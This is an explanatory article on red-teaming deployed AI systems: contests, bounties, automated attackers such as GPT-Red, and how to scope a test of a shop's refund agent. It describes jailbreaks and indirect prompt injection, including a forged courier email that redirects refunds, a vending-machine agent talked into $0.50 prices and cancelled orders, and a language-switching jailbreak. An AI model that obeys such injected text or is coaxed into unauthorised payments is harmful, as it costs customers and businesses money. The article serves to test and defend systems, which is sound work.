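# Red-teaming exercises and vulnerability showcases for deployed AI systems

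## What AI red-teaming and vulnerability showcases are

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail, by acting as an adversary or a careless user might, to find its weaknesses. A vulnerability showcase demonstrates such a failure to an audience. Companies, government agencies and non-profit groups run both, mostly on chatbots and on agents (AI systems that act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or making purchases). The failures they look for include hate speech, false election information and payments into the wrong account.

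The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, used the same definition. The order, as quoted in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, also listed things to look for: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse.

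Other bodies define red-teaming differently. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA treats it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude the in-house team Microsoft has had since 2018. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were preparing a technical specification on red-teaming, partly to set definitions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) calls the term a "big-tent idea" and warns that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company's statement that it has red-teamed a product therefore means little unless the company also says who attacked what, and how.

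### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule, so anyone can compare the scores. A red-teamer instead adapts each attempt to the previous reply. For example, a benchmark for a shop's chatbot might ask it 500 refund questions and count the wrong answers. A red-teamer might notice that the chatbot grants refunds more readily when a customer mentions a late delivery, and then write further messages to exploit that.

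At least for security, there is a case for having people search for new attacks instead of running a fixed test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real attackers keep searching for new attacks and fit them to a particular target, while models grow resistant to the known attacks in a fixed test. However, the results are harder to compare, because two teams of people rarely try the same things.

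Automation has blurred the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A program can now send thousands of hostile prompts and score the replies, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) places such approaches between the two. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI, classes even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests as red-teaming. NIST's ARIA programme instead distinguishes its evaluations by purpose, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming looks at adversarial or malicious use, and field testing observes people using the system in realistic settings.

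A penetration test is an authorised break-in. Under one of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network, often with the attackers' own tools. They mostly find conventional faults, such as a web form that runs commands when it should only accept a name, or an incorrectly set access rule. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, trace such faults to specific, isolated mistakes, which engineers can often repair with a small change to the code. An AI failure may not come from a specific line of code, and many of the best-known failures have no known fix. The attacker does not need to be a programmer either, because a prompt in ordinary English may be enough.

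The same review that Sinha and colleagues draw on shows how separately cyber and AI red teams have worked. Among 69 papers on cyber red teams, none described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting ordinary software. Some specialists want to keep the two fields separate, with dedicated disclosure centres and bounties for AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. This seems right for finished products, since a shop loses the same money whether a thief talks its chatbot into a refund or gets one through a refund server that has no password.

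Security professionals also object to the term "red-teaming" itself. In their trade, a red team examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues; the job was to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the work should begin when a firm first asks whether it needs AI at all. The objection has some merit, because a contest on a finished support agent can reveal wrong payouts only after the shop has decided to let the agent make payments.

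### The parts of a deployed system

What people actually use is seldom a model alone. A deployed system is the whole product in use. Take an online shop's support agent that reads customers' email and can issue refunds:

| Part | In the support agent | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model, perhaps rented from another company | It gives in to a persistent customer |
| Instructions | The shop's standing text on tone, refund policy and what to refuse | They do not mention partial refunds |
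| Filters | Separate programs that screen incoming email and outgoing replies | They miss hostile text in another language |
| Tools | Functions that look up an order, send a reply or issue a refund | The refund function does not check the order number |
| Permissions | Limits on the tools, such as a cap of 50 euros per refund | Nobody set a cap |
| Data | Order records, earlier emails, attachments | Strangers wrote some of it |

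When an email arrives, the incoming filter screens it. Ordinary software then joins the shop's instructions, the email and the order record into one text and passes it to the model. The model produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as one to refund 40 euros on an order. Software checks the request against the permissions, carries it out if allowed, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply to send.

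A jailbreak is a message from a user that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, a filter, or a limit on permissions. Here the customer might invent a story that gets the agent to ignore the refund policy, or coax it into writing abuse under the shop's name.

An indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, enters through content that the agent reads while doing its task. Suppose an honest customer forwards a courier's message about a damaged parcel, and a fraudster has hidden an instruction in it to send the refund to a different account. The customer may well be the one who loses money. Direct and indirect injections can both reach an agent that works from an inbox by email, so the difference is whether the hostile text comes from the person the agent is serving or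 from an outsider.

Both work because a language model has no separation between control and data, as one practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues put it, borrowing terms from networking. The shop's policy and the fraudster's hidden line reach the model as parts of one text, and nothing in the format marks the policy as binding. Training and filters reduce the danger, and permissions limit the damage when those defenses fail. For example, a refund function that pays only to the original card can't send money to the fraudster's account, even if the hidden line misleads the model.

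The way a system's parts are connected also affects how easily it can be attacked. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at DEF CON, the annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, where 495 people looked for faults in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate filter. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. The refusal therefore still depended on OLMo, which made jailbreaks easier. The judges discovered this only while processing the reports, and participants could not see it. The successful attacks worked against this particular setup, and a stricter configuration of the same two parts might have stopped some of them.

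### Flaws, vulnerabilities and a similar name

AI systems can cause harm without being attacked. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that language models had made up, harming the lawyers, their clients and the court. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" for such cases, meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Applied to whole systems, a flaw is any reproducible departure from how a system should behave, whether or not an attacker is involved. A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can exploit to cause harm. Others use "vulnerability" more loosely. NIST's entry for the term lists more than a dozen definitions, and several include weaknesses that someone triggers by accident.

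"Reproducible" matters because everyone expects these systems to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use to the vendor, but a report of an easy way to get email past it is valuable. If the support agent regularly tells customers that they have 60 days to return goods when the policy gives them 30, the mistake is a flaw. It is also a vulnerability if a customer can trigger it at will and use it to collect money. The mistake can be judged a flaw or a vulnerability only if the shop has stated what the agent should do. The organisers of the OLMo event had to write new documentation of the model's intended uses before anyone could report a departure from them.

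AI red-teaming is also easy to confuse with the use of AI to find faults in other software. Majumdar and colleagues list "AI-enhanced red teaming" among the newer methods of cybersecurity, in which testers use AI to test a network or a program. A language model that finds a bug in a web browser is doing security research on the browser, whereas one that writes hostile prompts for a chatbot is doing AI red-teaming, because its target is an AI system.

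### From war games to agent contests

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, American military simulations popularised the term during the Cold War. In the exercises the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union.

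Computer security had its own hired intruders, known as tiger teams, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems. Independent hackers gained acceptance more slowly. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify on the need for stronger security, which Singh and colleagues see as a sign that hackers had begun to be seen as professionals. But most companies were more likely to threaten a hacker than to pay one until the early 2010s, when Google, Facebook and others made it standard practice to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities.

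Microsoft's AI red team of 2018 extended red-teaming beyond security faults to offensive and false output. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google DeepMind used a language model to generate test cases, OpenAI brought in experts to examine its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic used crowdworkers, who decided for themselves what counted as harmful. After ChatGPT's release, the public took part too, and thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at DEF CON in August 2023. The contests of 2025 and 2026 targeted agents. In the one that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models. A hijacked agent can do more harm than a chatbot that only produces text, because it can send out a user's private data or run malicious code.

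### The forms it takes, and who uses the results

The practice takes four forms:

- A contest gives many people the same target, rules and deadline, and rewards those who make it fail.
- A commissioned test is an engagement in which chosen specialists examine a system for a client within an agreed scope.
- A bounty programme is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of faults.
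- A showcase puts a failure in front of an audience, often one that the presenters found beforehand.

Organisers mix these formats. The OLMo event, for example, was a two-day contest run as a bounty programme. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The results also go to people who use them in different ways. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an email and the support agent refunds 40 euros to a stranger. To reproduce and fix the failure, the agent's developer needs the exact email, a record of each step the agent took, and the details of the setup. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems surveyed in the paper had a standard field for the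 model's name and little else.

A shop considering buying the agent has less use for the email itself. It has its own refund policy, caps and inbox, so it needs to know whether the attack would work in that setting, how much it could lose, and whether a rival product would do better. CAISI reports that every model in the agent contest failed at least once, but that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not simply follow their capability. An attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attacks tried) can help the shop choose if the testers treated the products alike.

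A legislator deciding whether the problem calls for a rule needs to know how many products share it, who bears the loss, and whether existing law already gives someone a duty to prevent it. Watching the refund go through on a screen shows only that it can happen. CSET valued the 2023 DEF CON event as a way to educate the public about the need for testing, but warned regulators that a legal requirement to red-team would be "wide open for interpretation" without a shared definition of the term.

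## Choosing the kind of exercise and the people who take part

An organisation that wants to test an AI system has to decide who will attack it. The organisation can ask its own staff, hire specialists, hold a contest, or pay strangers for each fault they report. These groups differ in what they know about the system, which parts of it they may access, and who decides what happens to their findings.

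| Form | Good at finding | Access needed | Cost and time | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Faults that depend on how the system is built, including in unreleased versions | Can be complete: code, logs, and the model with its filters off | Salaries all year, but testing can start during design | The company |
| Commissioned experts | Faults in a field, language or type of attack the staff do not know | Whatever the contract allows, often before release | Fees for days or weeks of work, plus time to agree terms | Usually the client |
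| Open contest | Many different attacks on the same targets | A guarded or simulated copy that strangers can attack safely | Prizes, test environments and judging; often weeks to run | The organiser, sometimes with sponsors |
| Bounty programme | Faults that appear after release or take unusual skill or patience to find | The live product or a special account | Payment only for valid reports, but staff must read them all | The company, which decides what qualifies |

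The shop with the refund agent could start with its own engineers, who can read the refund function's code and quickly see whether it checks order numbers. They may not think of testing the agent in Polish or know how people commit refund fraud for a living, but a specialist hired for a week might. A contest would make less sense for a single shop, because many of the attacks would exploit weaknesses of the rented model, which the shop can't retrain. A bounty could be useful once real customers write to the agent, if someone has time to read the reports.

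Large developers have the resources to combine these forms. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would join OpenAI's staff in using its models to attack its defenses.

### Microsoft's team and its outside network

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by January 2025, when it published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own baddie team 'attacked' more than 100 generative AI products*, the team imitates real attackers, and over seven years it expanded its work from conventional vulnerabilities to risks specific to AI. It tested both open-source models and Microsoft's own Copilot products. The paper describes one vulnerability that had little to do with a model. In an application that used AI to process video, the team found an outdated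 copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, that an attacker could use to reach internal resources.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. It said that no internal team could cover everything, because many of the most serious failures come to light only with specialist knowledge, several languages or familiarity with a region.

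EXTRA has two parts. Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents for AI safety research, and it is building a network of specialists who will join its tests when their knowledge of a language, culture or technical field is needed. Only the network does red-teaming for Microsoft directly. The gifts carry no conditions, so labs can choose what to study and don't have to give Microsoft any test results. The gifts seem to be small. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which would pay for a few months of a researcher's time. If the other labs received the same amount, the 18 gifts totaled $450,000.

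### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. It also runs public contests on its Arena platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models.

Gray Swan relaunched the platform as Arena 2.0 on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it opened with the company's largest competition so far, on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

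Contestants attack agents inside simulated environments because hostile text planted on the open web could harm a bystander. Gray Swan tries to break out of these environments itself, asks third parties to try too, and monitors the agents for signs of escape. Its rules require a human to operate each agent, and it bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

In Gray Swan's public Arena, every model has its guardrails on. The company also runs private arenas for the large developers, where vetted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without guardrails. Those tests can show what a model would do if its guardrails failed, while the public ones are closer to what an ordinary attacker would face.

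Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the exercise because two of the sponsors are also its clients. The prizes give contestants a reason to break the models, which offers some protection against a flattering result. But Gray Swan builds the scenarios, and contestants can win prizes only for failures that those scenarios allow.

Finding contestants has become harder. When the first Arena opened in September 2024, the targets were mostly chatbots, and a talent for persuasion was enough. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent can require configuring a test environment, hiding text on a website or posting images to a forum. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack these systems. The Arena's channel on the chat service Discord grew to about 15,000 members and has not shrunk, but joining takes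 no skill, so membership is a poor measure of how many people can hijack an agent.

Gray Swan is responding by training newcomers. Arena 2.0 offers certificates and runs beginners' challenges between the big competitions, and top performers can earn invitations to help test real systems. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent without years of experience. If he is wrong, contests, commissioned tests and bounties will increasingly draw on the same few experts, and all three could miss an attack that none of those experts thinks of.

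### How bounty programmes admit, pay and limit participants

AI companies usually separate faults in their software from faults in how their models behave. The main programmes pay very different amounts:

- **OpenAI, software security.** A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.
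- **OpenAI, safety.** This public programme, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, covers hijacked agents and other abuse that could cause material harm. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.
- **OpenAI, biology.** In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one that works across many different harmful requests with little change.
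- **Anthropic, biology.** In May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed information about biological threats past its filters.
- **Google, AI products.** Google opened a separate programme in October 2025 with a top award of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Like OpenAI's safety programme, it excluded ordinary jailbreaks. Google paid $17 million in bug bounties altogether in 2025, as SecurityWeek reported.

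Both biology programmes admit only people the companies have approved. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI also promised to invite a list of testers it already trusted. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and sends invitations through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a copy of its latest model with the current filters, and a set of harmful questions that they must get the model to answer. Participants in both programmes sign confidentiality agreements.

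Restricting entry keeps dangerous questions and working jailbreaks out of circulation and limits the work for staff. When Anthropic (2025) ran an earlier round on filters it had not yet released, it kept the round invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly.

That workload has grown now that anyone can use AI to write a plausible bug report. According to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026), GitHub, which hosts software code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of such reports. OpenAI's software bounty instead multiplies the reward for reports that include a reliable demonstration, because it helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

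The terms also determine which faults people look for. OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine, which seems sensible. Its requirement that an attack to hijack an agent work at least half the time is more debatable. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five. If each attempt were independent, a fraudster who sent the shop's agent ten emails containing such an attack would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

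Payment rules have similar effects. The GPT-5.5 biology programme reserved its $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get all five test questions answered, so anyone who suspected that a rival was ahead had less reason to continue. Anthropic's programme pays for each new universal jailbreak, and the amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The maximum reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and then to $35,000. Anthropic may have raised it because its filters had become harder to beat, but it may also have been competing for scarce testers.

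The gap between software and safety rewards is harder to justify. OpenAI's top base payment for a software vulnerability is more than 13 times its maximum for a hijacked agent, yet either flaw could expose a customer's private data. OpenAI moves reports between its software and safety programmes, so some hijackings may earn the higher rate. If they don't, a skilled tester who works for money will look for software bugs instead.

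### What automated attackers add

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI has trained a model to do some of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training this attacker together with a group of defending models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls something that a real attacker might control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. It earns a reward when its text causes a failure, while the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI had noted that earlier automated attackers lacked this variety, often repeating known strategies or producing new ones that did not work.

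OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on its own copy of an earlier prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are difficult. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average contestant is a poor measure of human skill. A program can also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person who writes each prompt by hand. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-Red produces many successful attacks, but weaker evidence that it outperforms the best human testers.

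GPT-Red also succeeded against a deployed AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automation is better at searching a fixed list of harms, but argues that it can't find harms missing from the list. He compares this with research on bank security before the 1990s. Cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics, while almost all cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedure.

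Gaikwad also ran a small experiment in which he put 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, in English and five other languages. None of the English requests produced an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 translated ones (9.3%) did. Software translated the requests and graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the grades, so the exact rate is uncertain. The experiment also supports a narrower claim than his argument, because software could do the rest once a person had decided to try Swahili and Bengali, and the benchmark already listed the harms.

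Automated attackers can find new methods, too. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack involving fake reasoning text, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. But OpenAI had specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success. People are still needed to decide which harms, languages and settings are worth testing. A practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming in organisations, said that in an unfamiliar field, experts have to write the first examples before an automated tool has anything to build on.

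Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained using GPT-Red's approach, suggest another reason to keep outsiders involved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that succeeded in OpenAI's own automated test fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21%. When Gray Swan tested the same two models with 1,810 attacks collected in its Arena, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different scenarios and counted successes differently, but the training seems to have helped most against attacks like those used in it.

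### The strain on testers

People who test for violent abuse or encouragement of self-harm have to ask for such material as well as read it. Unlike content moderators, who review what others have posted, they may spend hours playing an abuser and pushing the conversation further. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues treat the effect on testers' mental health as a workplace safety problem and look for remedies in other jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. Microsoft's paper on its 100 products also calls for mental health support and for procedures that let testers stop when they need to.

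The form of the exercise affects who can support participants working on difficult topics. An employer can rotate those topics among staff and pay for counselling. A bounty hunter may work alone at home and earn nothing unless they succeed, which gives them a reason to continue when it would be better to stop. Organisers can let participants choose their topics and use automated attackers for the worst ones, but a person still has to look at doubtful outputs to judge whether they are harmful.

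### The "security theater" objection

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which raised the charge of "security theater", Feffer and colleagues reviewed company exercises and research papers and found little common practice. The exercises often had vague stated purposes, and they differed in what people attacked, who the attackers were, what resources they had, and what the company did with the results. With so little agreement, even a few employees chatting with a product for an afternoon could count as red-teaming.

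Feffer and colleagues' complaint about vagueness barely applies to some later exercises, which are described in much more detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty asked for one prompt that would get all five questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, so it is clear what counts as a win. The Astra system card states that its jailbreak tests targeted the model without the filters used in the product. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a harder test, attackers adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt they were allowed.

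Their doubt about reassurance is harder to answer. OpenAI chose the harms and published the results itself, including those from Gray Swan. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data change. A customer can therefore learn that Astra resisted these attacks better than Sol, but can't use the two companies' reports to rank it against a rival's model. Outsiders learn even less from private bounties. If a company announces no award, the public can't tell whether strong testers failed or hardly anyone tried.

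Shared methods would help, but they are still in development. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) sets out plans to work with CAISI and NIST on more reproducible adversarial tests, with common datasets and procedures. Gaikwad proposes that benchmark publishers state which languages, jurisdictions and settings a test leaves out, which they could do immediately. Vendors could do the same for red-teaming. If a vendor disclosed that it had tested a support agent only in English, a shop using the agent would know to ask about customers who write in Polish.

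## Setting the scope and the rules

Testers need written rules before they start. The organiser has to make several decisions, each of which limits what the exercise can find: which version of the system the testers will attack, which harms matter, what the imagined attacker knows and controls, what counts as success, what is off limits, and when testing ends.

The example is again the shop's support agent, which can refund up to 50 euros at a time. The shop rents the language model but wrote the instructions and the refund function itself.

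### Choosing the version and the setting

A product's name isn't enough to identify what people tested, because the vendor may update the model and the shop may edit its instructions during a month of testing. The shop should record the model's exact version, the instructions, the filter settings, the tools and the permissions, and keep them fixed. If it has to change something midway, it should count the attempts before and after the change separately. A short trial run also helps, and one might have revealed the filter setting that made OLMo easier to jailbreak at DEF CON.

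The shop must also choose between the model alone, a simulated copy of the product, and the live product:

| Target | What testers can learn | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | How the model responds with no filters or tools around it | Filters, tools and permissions, and whether a bad reply would lead to a payment |
| Simulated product | Whether an attack gets through the whole system, including attacks too harmful to try on real customers | Anything the copy gets wrong, such as messy order records, the payment company's fraud checks, or staff who notice odd refunds |
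| Live product | Whether an attack works against the real system, data and staff | Attacks that could hurt customers or interrupt the service, because the rules have to forbid them |

Testing the model alone can overstate or understate the shop's risk. The model might agree to a 5,000-euro refund that the cap would block. It might also resist every trick while the refund function pays out on someone else's order.

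The live product is the most realistic target, but testers can try the least on it. For example, they should not make an agent email out a real customer list just to see whether it will. As a compromise, Anthropic gives approved bounty testers a separate, filtered copy of its model, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. The separate copy presumably also helps Anthropic tell testers apart from real attackers.

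The shop chooses a simulated copy with 200 invented customers, an inbox that only testers can write to, and the payment company's test mode, in which no money moves. Afterwards, its staff will repeat a few of the successful attacks on the live agent, using their own accounts and orders. That should show whether those attacks also work outside the simulation.

### Choosing the harms and the attackers

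Of the dozens of harms the shop could worry about, it picks three that would cost it money or expose a customer: refunds that its policy forbids, refunds sent to the wrong person, and disclosure of a customer's address. It leaves out offensive replies for now because people disagree about what is offensive.

The judges at DEF CON had that problem. McGregor and colleagues explain that some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and that some material is illegal or taboo in one culture but legal or even celebrated in another. They advise a vendor to prohibit any use it can't judge reports about. They also distinguish between listing what a system must not do and listing what it may do, with everything else forbidden. The second approach suits the shop, whose agent has only one job. If the shop states that the agent may discuss only orders, returns and refunds, a tester who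 gets tax advice from it has found a violation.

An organiser can also choose which harms to include by how easily it could fix them. OpenAI considers rewards case by case for flaws outside the listed categories of its safety bounty if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This spares engineers reports they can't act on, but it can also exclude serious faults with no known fix, which a shop deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds would especially want to know about.

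The next step is to write a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they control. The shop's threat model describes two people.

A dishonest customer has an account and a real order, can write to the agent as often as they like, and sees every reply. They want money the shop doesn't owe them, or another customer's address.

A fraudster has no customer account and controls only text that reaches the agent inside someone else's email, such as a fake courier notice that an honest customer forwards. They never see the agent's reply, and they want the refund sent to their own bank account. This threat exists because the shop lets customers name a new bank account when their old card has expired.

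The threat model leaves out dishonest employees, thieves who have a customer's email password, and intruders on the shop's servers. The shop needs other tests for these threats, such as a penetration test of its servers.

The shop also has to decide how much to tell the testers. It gives them the agent's instructions, since a patient attacker might extract or guess much of that text, and a two-week test is too short to spend on guessing. McGregor and colleagues think that knowing how the filter and the model were connected might have helped participants at DEF CON. The shop must also decide what testers can use, because some known attacks need a program that sends many prompts, or access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). The shop allows programs, but it can't offer the weights of a model it rents.

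### Defining success

For each harm, the shop writes a criterion that software can check:

| Target behaviour | Attacker | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids | Dishonest customer | The payment log shows a refund on an order past the 30-day limit, or refunds of more than 50 euros in total on one order |
| The agent sends a refund to the wrong account | Fraudster | A test customer forwards the tester's text, and the log shows a refund to an account that the customer did not choose |
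| The agent reveals someone's address | Dishonest customer | A code word that the shop placed in another invented customer's address appears in an email to the tester |

The first criterion is stricter than the software's cap. The cap applies to each refund separately, so the software would allow two 40-euro refunds on one order, but the shop wants staff to approve refunds totalling more than 50 euros per order. A tester who splits a refund this way has succeeded.

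The shop can check the first two cases in the payment log and the third with a text search. A criterion such as "the agent writes something abusive" would need a person or an automated judge to read the replies. The shop doesn't count promises, so a tester has not succeeded if the agent agrees to a refund but never pays it. A shop that thinks customers could hold it to such promises should add them as a fourth behaviour.

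OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set much the same goal as the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, with ten questions instead of five. It limited the target to one product, ChatGPT agent, but still required someone to judge the answers.

Language models vary from run to run, so the shop also has to say how often an attack must work. It decides to rerun each reported attack 20 times, each time on a fresh copy, and to accept the report if at least two runs succeed. If the runs are independent, an attack that works one time in five would pass this test 93% of the time, and one that works one time in a hundred would pass less than 2% of the time. The shop's 10% threshold is lower than the 50% in OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents.

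The right threshold depends on how easily an attacker can try again. A fraudster who can send thousands of emails might profit from an attack that works once in a hundred tries, so the shop should lower its threshold if nothing limits how many emails from a stranger reach the agent.

### What testers must not do, and when they stop

Rules for ordinary security testing are a useful starting point. In its software bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than they need to prove a vulnerability. It also forbids them to keep data they come across, disrupt the service, attack other people's accounts or trick Anthropic's staff.

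Two of these rules need changes before the shop can use them. Security programmes often forbid social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. The point of this exercise is to persuade the support agent, so the shop has to say that testers may manipulate the agent but not its staff. The ban on attacking other people's accounts would rule out tests of indirect prompt injection, which needs a victim. The shop therefore gives each tester two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the customer being attacked.

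Its exclusions are:

- Testers use only the simulated copy and the accounts that the shop supplies.
- They do not contact or deceive the shop's staff or real customers.
- They do not attack the model vendor, the email provider or the payment company.
- They do not flood the system. Programs may send at most ten emails a minute.
- If a real person's data appears, they stop, report it and keep no copy.

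Real criminals would ignore these limits, and some do phone staff. The shop should list the exclusions with the results so that nobody assumes an untested route is safe.

An attempt is one email conversation of up to ten messages from the tester. Testing continues after the first success and ends after 200 attempts at each behaviour or ten working days, whichever comes first. Because the limit is set in advance, testers can't stop as soon as they have something to show, or continue until they do. The 20 reruns don't count as attempts.

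The rules also include an emergency stop. Everyone pauses if an email leaves the simulated copy, real customer data appears, or real money moves. A named engineer can switch the copy off at any hour.

### How the rules changed at DEF CON

The organisers of the second Generative Red Team event, the OLMo contest at DEF CON in August 2024, had to change the rules during the competition. They had planned the event in three months. According to McGregor and colleagues, the organisers gave participants little direction because they hoped for creative approaches. Participants received a rubric with three criteria: whether the problem was important, whether evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation.

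That documentation was a model card, a public description of what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made its claims too ambitious. According to a participant who wrote about the event for CSET, one claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Participants needed many samples to refute this. One toxic answer doesn't contradict the claim, and even two in 20 are weak evidence, because a model that refuses exactly 95% of such questions would fail at least twice in 20 tries about a quarter of the time. The same model would fail 20 or more times in 200 tries less than 1% of the time.

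Most participants instead tried to get past the filter, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked. Although one working attack can be enough in conventional security, the judges returned most submissions at the first stage of review, usually because they showed a known type of failure only once.

To keep participants interested, the judges introduced two levels of payment during the first day, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so at the end of the day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. On the second day, according to CSET's participant, the instructions called for hundreds of samples to earn $500 and required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages.

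The English rule saved the judges work, but it excluded switching between Japanese and Korean, the method that had just earned the same participant a first bounty. A vendor whose customers write in those languages would want to know about that attack.

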